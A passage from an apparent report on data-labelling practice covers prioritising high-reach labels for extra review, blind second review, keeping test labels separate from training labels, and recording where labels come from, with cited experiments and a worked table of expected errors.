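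| Labels that get two extra reviews | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 900,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 807,000 |
| The 1,000 with the greatest reach | 576,000 |

The arithmetic is strong, but experiments support it only modestly. In Bodner's tests, correcting the most frequently retrieved examples recovered slightly more accuracy than correcting random ones, but the difference may have been due to chance. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' tests, getting answers for the problems with the largest actual gaps helped the two larger models but not the smallest. A platform also has to estimate a label's reach before the label spreads, for example from how quickly people are sharing a post.

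Second reviewers should work without seeing the first vote. The Dutch police experiment partly supports this, since reviewers agreed more when they could see earlier votes. But it did not measure accuracy, so the claim that blind review gives better labels rests on the argument that independent mistakes are easier to catch. Reviewers can still discuss a case after voting on it alone. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers scored the proposals alone before they talked, and the final comparison used people who had not taken part in the conversation.

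Developers should also keep the labels they use to test a model separate from those they use to train it. The case for this rests mainly on argument, and separation alone is not enough. If the same mistake affects 10% of the labels in both sets, a model that has learned the correct rule scores 90% on the test, while one that has learned the mistake scores 100%. At least some test labels should therefore come from different people, who work from the rule rather than from earlier decisions. These labels take up a noticeable share of a small budget, and even with 100 of them, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

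The case for recording where labels come from rests on argument and practical examples, such as YouTube releasing all the copyright claims that depend on a bad reference file. No experiment has compared similar pipelines with and without such records. With few labels, though, keeping these records takes little work. They should include how confident the labeller was and whether a discussion changed the label, because in TASTE the labels were better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and remained confident.
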